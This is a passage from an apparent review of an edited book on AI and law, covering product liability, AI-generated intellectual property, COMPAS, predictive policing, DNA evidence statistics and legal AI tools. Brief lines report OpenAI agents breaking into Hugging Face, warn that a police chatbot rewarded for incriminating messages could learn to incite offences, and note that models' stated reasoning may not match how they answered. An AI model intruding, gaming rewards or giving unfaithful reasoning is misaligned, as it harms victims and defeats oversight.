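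The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so a system the hospital bought in 2025 generally remains under the 1985 rules. Member states must change their laws by 9 December, and many have been slow. In June, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted draft bills in about a third of them. On 4 December, Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. The delay matters because people cannot normally enforce a directive directly against a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, the patient would have to ask the court to interpret the old law in line with the new directive, or try to claim her loss from the state.

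The withdrawn proposal has found new supporters. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported that, in an October debate, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. But the Act leaves compensation to other laws. The debate followed an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new directive would not compensate Hugging Face, because it covers only natural persons. It would not help De Conca's Alice either, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination alone.

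### From gaps to overlaps

Custers, one of the book's editors, later wrote *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (2025) with Lahmann and Scott. The paper defines a liability gap as a mismatch between legal liability and moral responsibility, and distinguishes four types.

| Type of gap | How it could arise with the missed tumour |
|---|---|
| Nobody is liable | The system made the decision and nobody was careless |
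| The wrong person is liable | The radiologist pays for an error she could not have detected |
| Several people are liable but blame each other | The hospital blames the software and the developer blames how the hospital used it |
| Several legal regimes compete | A foreign developer complied with its own country's law and the patient cannot sue it there |

The new definition changes the book's account in two ways. De Conca emphasizes the result for the injured person, but under this definition there can be a gap even if the victim is fully compensated, because the wrong person paid. An injury can also go uncompensated without there being a gap. Custers and colleagues compare a person struck by lightning, for which nobody is responsible, with one injured by an autonomous drone that crashes while avoiding a passenger plane. The drone did what its makers intended, but people chose to fly it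 and benefited from doing so.

They propose that developers, deployers and users share responsibility for a system, because they often improve it together. Everyone involved would be liable unless they could prove they had no control at all, and each would pay a share that reflected their influence. Anyone who could notice a danger but not fix it would have a duty to report it. For highly autonomous systems, they add fiduciary duties, the demanding duties of care and loyalty that a lawyer owes a client in common law countries such as England.

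Although the reversed burden of proof would help the patient, proportionate shares could leave her without full compensation. Suppose a court sets her loss at €300,000 and assigns half to the developer, 30% to the hospital and 20% to the radiologist. If the developer is bankrupt, she receives only €150,000. Under joint and several liability, which the new directive allows when several companies are liable for the same damage, she could recover the full sum from any one of them that can pay. Custers and colleagues reject that model because it ignores how much each party contributed. They acknowledge that suing ten parties costs more than suing one and say that procedural law should address this, but they do not explain how.

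A fiduciary duty requires loyalty, such as a lawyer owes a client, but a developer serves thousands of patients with conflicting interests. A more sensitive system would find more tumours but also lead to more unnecessary biopsies for healthy people, and the developer cannot work out from a duty of loyalty how sensitive to make it. Custers and colleagues concede that the concept may be hard to adopt in civil law countries, which include most of the EU, and that their approach may discourage innovation. They also cite the AI Liability Directive as evidence that the EU was moving in their direction, but the Commission announced the directive's withdrawal a month after their article appeared online.

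### Who owns what AI makes?

In chapter 17, Smits and Borghuis ask who holds the intellectual property rights in the text, images, music and other material that generative AI produces. The question became practical for millions of people when ChatGPT appeared less than five months after the book. The candidates include the developer, the user and the system itself, or nobody may own the output. Giving the rights to the developer would let a company charge for the tool and then claim what its customers make with it. The developer would also struggle to enforce those rights, because users could avoid mentioning that they had used AI.

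Patent offices and courts have mostly refused to treat an AI system as an owner. The physicist Stephen Thaler named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor in patent applications from 2018. A European Patent Office board of appeal rejected this in December 2021, as did the UK Supreme Court in 2023. Germany's Federal Court of Justice also required a human inventor in 2024, but allowed Thaler to name himself and add that he had prompted DABUS. Companies can therefore still seek patents on inventions made with AI if they name a person as the inventor. They also have a reason to exaggerate the human role, because the European Patent Office does not check whether the named inventor made the invention.

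Copyright protects original works as soon as someone creates them, but countries disagree about whether a person who prompts an AI counts as the author. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give a user enough control to be the author, although people can own their own edits and their arrangement of the material. Two months later, an American appeals court ruled that a machine cannot be an author. In 2023, however, the Beijing Internet Court protected an AI-generated image because the user had made creative choices through prompts and settings. A designer who generates a poster with a few prompts might therefore be able to stop others from copying it in Beijing but not in New York.

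Ownership also doesn't settle who pays if an AI's output copies someone else's work. In November 2025 a Munich court held OpenAI, not its users, responsible when ChatGPT reproduced copyrighted song lyrics in response to simple prompts.

### Boardrooms and prices

The remaining private law chapters concern companies. Chapter 18 considers how more autonomous AI would affect boardrooms, where directors who follow a system's advice still owe their duties to the company. Chapters 19 and 20 turn to competition and pricing. EU law prohibits companies from coordinating prices, but the ban applies only if there is some form of agreement or contact between them. If two shops' pricing programs separately learn that neither gains from undercutting the other, customers pay more, but there may be no agreement to punish. With personalised pricing, one shop may charge two customers different amounts for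 the same item. Since May 2022, EU rules have required online traders to tell consumers when they personalise a price by automated means, but not to reveal what anyone else paid.

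## How does the book treat AI as a tool of police, courts, lawyers and lawmakers?

In *AI in Criminal Law* (chapter 11), Custers covers both themes of the book, since criminals use AI to break the law and the police use it to catch them. The chapter follows the usual division between substantive criminal law, which defines crimes and how courts may punish them, and procedural criminal law, which governs how the authorities investigate and prove them. Sentencing could belong to either. In a Dutch article on the same subject, *Artificiële intelligentie in het strafrecht*, Custers (2021) counts it as substantive law because criminal codes set a maximum punishment for each offence, although lawyers often treat it as a separate field.

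Custers promises to use only real examples of technology that is self-learning and autonomous, but not all of his examples clearly fit that description. He himself calls OXREC, which the Dutch probation service uses, an actuarial tool. Such a tool calculates risk from statistics and need not learn anything after its designers finish it. In an interview summarised in Leiden University's *What does the popularity of AI mean for the legal field?* (September 2025), he remarked that much of what people call AI is more or less traditional data analysis.

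### Fraud, deepfakes and sentencing

Criminals can improve fraudulent messages the way online shops often improve their pages, by showing different people slightly different versions, keeping whichever works better, and repeating the test. Custers points out that this needs no personal data, because it measures what works on people in general. Criminals also use profiling, which does need personal data, to pick out victims who look wealthy or easy to deceive and to recruit people who will help launder the proceeds.

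Existing offences mostly cover this conduct, since a fraudulent message is still fraud when the sender has tested it carefully. Deepfakes, which are realistic images or recordings that AI generates or alters, are a harder case because making one may not break any law. Custers suggests that the criminal law should perhaps prohibit several types. The EU has since gone some way towards this with a 2024 directive, which gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise publishing fake sexual images of people without their consent, if serious harm is likely.

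His political example is less reliable. He writes that the president of Gabon addressed his country in a deepfake video in 2019, shortly before an attempted coup. Opponents suspected a deepfake, but forensic analysts later found no sign of manipulation. If the analysts were right, suspicion alone caused the damage, and a ban on making deepfakes would not have prevented it.

Custers compares a sentencing judge to a doctor who chooses a treatment based on what worked for similar patients. With enough data on past offenders, courts could choose the sanction or training programme most likely to prevent another offence. But medical researchers can assign treatments at random, whereas judges tend to send the more dangerous offenders to prison. If former prisoners reoffend more often than people who did community service, more data of the same kind will not show whether prison made them more likely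 to reoffend or the judges correctly identified the higher risks.

Risk assessment instruments estimate how likely a person is to offend again. Several American states use one called COMPAS, and Custers writes that the courts give its results heavy weight. He sees advantages in structure and cost, but says such tools do not seem to outperform human experts. In a 2018 test by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, COMPAS was correct for roughly 65% of defendants, and groups of volunteers recruited online were correct for 67%.

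Custers also writes that COMPAS seemed to give African Americans systematically higher risk scores. The 2016 ProPublica investigation he cites found, more specifically, that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups.

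Both sides can be right, because a tool can be equally reliable for two groups and still wrongly label a larger share of one. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend and 20 of 100 in another. A tool labels 60 people in the first group and 20 in the second as high risk, and 60% of those it labels in each group do reoffend. But it also labels 24 of the 50 people in the first group who do not reoffend, compared with 8 of the 80 in the second. A court has to decide which kind of equality matters before it can call the tool fair. Removing ethnicity from the data does not avoid this choice because, as Custers notes, software can often infer ethnicity from other characteristics. OXREC, for instance, uses income and neighbourhood deprivation.

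### Predictive policing, Sweetie and Hansken

Predictive policing uses data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. The best-known product is a heat map that marks districts with high crime rates, which AI can update in real time and project into the future. Custers warns that crime may move elsewhere, that some groups may suffer more than others, and that officers may develop tunnel vision. Another problem is that police records contain only the crimes the police learned about. If officers patrol one district twice as heavily because the map marks it, they will find more minor offences there, and the next map will mark it more strongly even if the neighbouring district has just as much crime.

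Custers's most concrete example of AI that takes part in an investigation is Sweetie, a chatbot that poses as a ten-year-old girl from the Philippines to identify adults who seek sexual contact with children online. He argues that its ability to pass for human was not an issue, since about 20,000 men contacted it believing it was a real child. But those contacts date from 2013, when staff of the charity Terre des Hommes wrote Sweetie's messages themselves. They show that a computer-generated image convinced people, but not that software could hold the conversation, which was the purpose of the later version, Sweetie 2.0.

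The chatbot's main legal problem is entrapment. In *Teixeira de Castro v Portugal* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights distinguished officers who investigate in an essentially passive way from officers who incite an offence that would not otherwise have happened. Incitement makes the trial unfair. A chatbot is legally safer if it waits for the other person to raise the subject, but one that learns may not keep waiting. If its designers reward it for obtaining incriminating messages, it will tend to learn to encourage them, even if no officer wanted that.

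Some courts also had difficulty convicting people because no child existed. Legislators can solve that problem. Since 2019, for example, the Dutch offence of online grooming has covered approaches to a virtual child. But such a law does not settle whether the chatbot went too far.

Hansken, a system built by the Netherlands Forensic Institute, automatically labels the text, video and audio on seized phones and computers and makes everything searchable. Custers values its speed, because the first 48 hours of an investigation are often decisive, and says that investigators overlook relevant data less often with it. He pays less attention to the defence, which may need the same tool to find a message that points to someone else. In *Sigurður Einarsson v Iceland* (2019), prosecutors had used search software on a mass of seized data. The European Court of Human Rights considered that refusing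 the defence further searches would in principle raise a fair trial issue, but found no violation on this point, partly because the defendants had never sought a court order.

### DNA and the weight of evidence

DNA from a crime scene is often a mixture from several people. Probabilistic genotyping software assesses whether a suspect's DNA is part of the mixture. Custers gives the example of a match with a 95% likelihood and an error margin of 3 percentage points, or a range of 92% to 98%. He argues that very large amounts of data and self-learning systems can narrow the margin and so make the evidence more reliable.

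A margin of this kind usually measures only the uncertainty that comes from a limited number of tests. In an invented example, a laboratory tests its software on 200 samples and gets 190 right, which is 95%, with a margin of about 3 points. After 20,000 tests with the same success rate, the margin falls to about 0.3 points. But suppose every test used a fresh mixture from two people, while the sample in court is an old mixture from four, a type on which the software is right only 80% of the time. The larger test's range of 94.7% to 95.3% is then wrong for this case, and more data of the same kind would make the court more confident in the wrong figure. Custers warns that data may contain errors, but he does not apply the warning to this argument.

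Even a sound figure for the match is not the probability of guilt. In a second invented example, the person who left the DNA is one of 50,001 people in a city, and each of the others has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching the partial profile. The police find a man through a DNA database and have no other evidence. About five people in the city will match by coincidence, besides the one who left the DNA, so the chance that he is the source is only about one in six. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

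odds after the match = odds before the match × likelihood ratio

1 to 5 = (1 to 50,000) × 10,000

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the match is if the man is the source than if he is not. A prosecutor who told the court that there was only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the man was innocent would be committing the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance that someone who is not the source would match with the chance that someone who matches is not the source.

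Suppose phone records then place the man near the scene, and such records are 100 times more likely if he is the source than if he is not. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds that he is the source rise to 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. He may still have left his DNA there on an innocent visit. A clean profile from one person is usually much rarer than 1 in 10,000, so the difficulty is greatest with the partial and mixed profiles for which laboratories need the software.

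Custers hopes that AI will help courts by setting out rival scenarios and calculating how well the evidence supports each one. This could be useful because people tend to find stories more convincing than statistics. Someone still has to choose the starting odds, though, and those odds can determine the result. If investigators had good reason to limit the possible sources to 501 people, the DNA match alone would give a 95% probability that the matching person was the source.

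### Is the analysis of data hardly regulated?

Custers's main legal claim is that criminal law, including data protection law, strictly regulates the collection of data but hardly regulates its analysis, so the police are largely free to analyse the data they have as they like. He proposes rules on analysis that would increase transparency and protect everyone involved in criminal proceedings, not only suspects.

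Taken literally, the claim was too strong even in 2022. The EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, the data protection law for police and prosecutors, covers the use of personal data as well as its collection. It prohibits decisions with serious effects that are based solely on automated processing, unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards. It also bans profiling that discriminates on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnic origin. But the first ban may not apply if a detective reads the software's output before acting, and a code of criminal procedure can require a warrant to seize a phone without specifying what software may do with the contents.

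Stoykova (2026), in *AI ADRIFT*, supports this narrower version of the claim. Her report on a seminar of scholars, police and policymakers in Groningen notes a lack of research on whether police forces use the directive's safeguards. She considers criminal procedure better suited than the AI Act to holding the police accountable, but says it has not yet adapted to AI. She also finds no clear legal basis for training police AI on personal data. The report does not survey national laws, but it draws on people who work with the rules.

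Courts have tightened the rules on police access to seized phones. In *Landeck* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that the directive applies when police try to get into a seized phone, and that a court or independent authority must normally approve access first. The Dutch Supreme Court followed in March 2025, requiring approval for searches that go beyond a limited intrusion into private life. Both rulings restrict access to the data but leave the police considerable freedom in how they analyse it.

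The AI Act regulates analysis more directly, but it treats Custers's examples very differently.

| Use of AI | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Predicting that someone will offend solely from a profile or personality traits | Banned since February 2025 |
| Estimating the risk of reoffending on a broader basis, as COMPAS and OXREC do | High-risk |
| Evaluating the reliability of evidence | High-risk |
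| Mapping where crime is likely | Generally neither banned nor high-risk |
| Searching seized data, as Hansken does | Depends on the use, and high-risk if it profiles people |

High-risk systems must meet standards for data quality, accuracy and human oversight, although the Commission's proposed delay to December 2027 would also apply to these uses. Once those duties apply, Custers's description of the regulation of data analysis as "virtually absent" will no longer be true. But Stoykova points out that a tool for summarising case files may count as low-risk and still draw investigators towards particular facts or suspects. She also doubts that the Act's right to an explanation is enough in a criminal trial, where the defence must be able to challenge and cross-examine the evidence. Her example of a risk assessment instrument is RisCanvi, which Catalonia has used since 2009. Its designers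 intended it for trained teams, but judges and prosecutors who lack that training also receive its results.

### Opaque models against VAT fraud

In chapter 12, Aleksandra Bal discusses black-box (opaque) models as a tool for tax authorities to fight VAT fraud. In one common type, a company buys goods from another EU country without paying VAT, sells them with VAT added, and disappears before handing over the tax. Such a company may exist for only a few months, so a model that spots suspicious trading early could save a great deal of money.

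An opaque model is easier to defend if it only chooses which companies to inspect, because the inspector must then find evidence that stands on its own. If the authority refuses a refund because of the score, the company cannot challenge the reasons, because nobody can state them. Selection alone can also do harm. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the use of SyRI, a Dutch system that linked personal data to flag possible benefit and tax fraud, because its workings were not transparent enough to check. Leiden University cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a painful example of discriminatory results. The tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, and its model for selecting applications used nationality as a factor.

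### What lawyers know about their tools

Weinstein (2022), in *Lawyers' Perceptions on the Use of AI*, asks what lawyers know about AI tools and whether the tools can give a firm a lasting advantage over its competitors. He compared published surveys of lawyers, mostly from 2019 and 2020, then asked three British legal technology professionals who were not practising lawyers a set of open questions.

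The chapter's table lists nine surveys and its text uses ten. Weinstein could not examine one of them, the American Bar Association's, which cost $2,000. Most of the others came from companies that sell legal research or technology, and he acknowledges the risk of bias. He preferred samples of more than 300 people, but the LexisNexis survey had only 163 respondents, all from large American firms. Oxford University and the Law Society of England and Wales, which had no such commercial interest, approached more than 10,000 solicitors for their survey but obtained only 353 usable answers, so the people who replied may have been unusually interested in technology.

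Even among them, only 27% used AI for legal research and 16% for due diligence, which means checking a company's affairs before a deal. Solicitors who worked in teams with data scientists and other specialists used it more, 37% of them for due diligence. In the United States, 23% of respondents to a 2019 Bloomberg Law survey reported using legal technology with AI. Bloomberg's analyst suspected that many of the rest used it without knowing, because ordinary legal search tools contain it. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, gives this some support by reporting that the legal database Westlaw has used machine learning for more than a decade.

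Weinstein concludes that awareness of AI is uneven and that firms lack agreed ways to measure whether the tools are worth the money. In one survey, only 7% of respondents had formal measures. These conclusions are plausible, but his method adds little to the original surveys. He calls it a meta-synthesis, which he defines as combining qualitative case studies, but most of his material is percentages from surveys with different questions and respondents. He also says his three experts confirm the findings. One did call some products "quite clunky", but three people cannot confirm figures about a whole profession.

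Later surveys found more interest in AI. In a 2023 Thomson Reuters survey cited by COHUBICOL, 82% of respondents thought generative AI could be applied to legal work, but only 51% thought it should be. In the American Bar Association's survey, 11% of respondents used AI in 2023 and 30% in 2024. The 2023 figure is less than half of what Bloomberg Law had found four years earlier. Lawyers had surely not stopped using AI in the meantime, so the difference must come largely from who answered and what they understood by AI. The rise within the bar association's survey is better evidence of growth than any comparison with Weinstein's figures.

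Leiden University reports that Custers, in his 2025 interview, also worried that AI could undermine equality of arms, the principle that each side in a trial must have a fair chance to present its case. Large law firms can use AI to search thousands of cases for the point they need, but the tools are expensive and require expertise. Chatbots may partly offset this advantage, since someone who could never afford a lawyer can now get a draft argument for almost nothing. But the draft may be wrong. In 2023 a New York court fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they relied on cases that ChatGPT had invented. A person without legal training is even less likely to notice such an error, so the richer party may keep its advantage because it can check the work.

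### Lawmakers, scholars and AI as law

Annemarie Drahmann and Anne Meuwese give an overview of AI and lawmaking in chapter 22. In 2023, after the book was published, the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil passed an ordinance on stolen water meters, and a councillor then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. In 2025 the Scottish government used an AI tool called Consult to sort more than 2,000 public responses on cosmetic procedures by theme. Sorting responses may carry the greater risk, although the Brazilian case attracted more attention. Councillors can read a draft before they vote on it, but ministers who read only a summary cannot tell whether the software has put an unusual but important objection under the wrong heading, unless officials check the original responses.

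In chapter 23, Antonella Zarra applies machine learning to what legal scholars have written about AI. *Return of the AI* (Rosca, Covrig and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study of the same literature, used one such method, topic modelling, in which software finds words that tend to occur together. If "vehicle", "driver" and "insurance" often appear in the same articles, the software groups them, and a researcher might label the group "self-driving cars". The project collected 3,931 articles from HeinOnline, a commercial database of law journals (University of Oxford Faculty of Law, 2019).

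Rosca and colleagues found that the algorithm and a human expert often agreed on which articles were similar. The method can therefore help researchers sort through more articles than anyone could read. It is much less suited to judging arguments, because articles for and against legal personhood for robots may use nearly the same words, and the software would probably group them together.

In chapter 24, Bart Verheij proposes studying AI as law, an idea he set out in a 2020 article. He takes legal reasoning as a model for designing AI, because lawyers have long worked with rules that have exceptions, precedents that conflict and arguments that later arguments defeat. Most of the book instead treats law as a set of limits on AI, or AI as a tool for lawyers.

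For example, a park may ban vehicles. If an ambulance drives in, a system trained on past fines might correctly predict that the driver will not be fined. A system of the kind Verheij has in mind would also state the rule, the exception for emergencies and why the exception applies, so someone could object that the ambulance was only taking a short cut. Similarly, a defendant can do little with a COMPAS score given without reasons, but could dispute a reason. However, the stated reason must be the one the system actually used. Current language models write fluent legal arguments, but researchers have found that the reasoning a model gives does not always match how it reached its answer.
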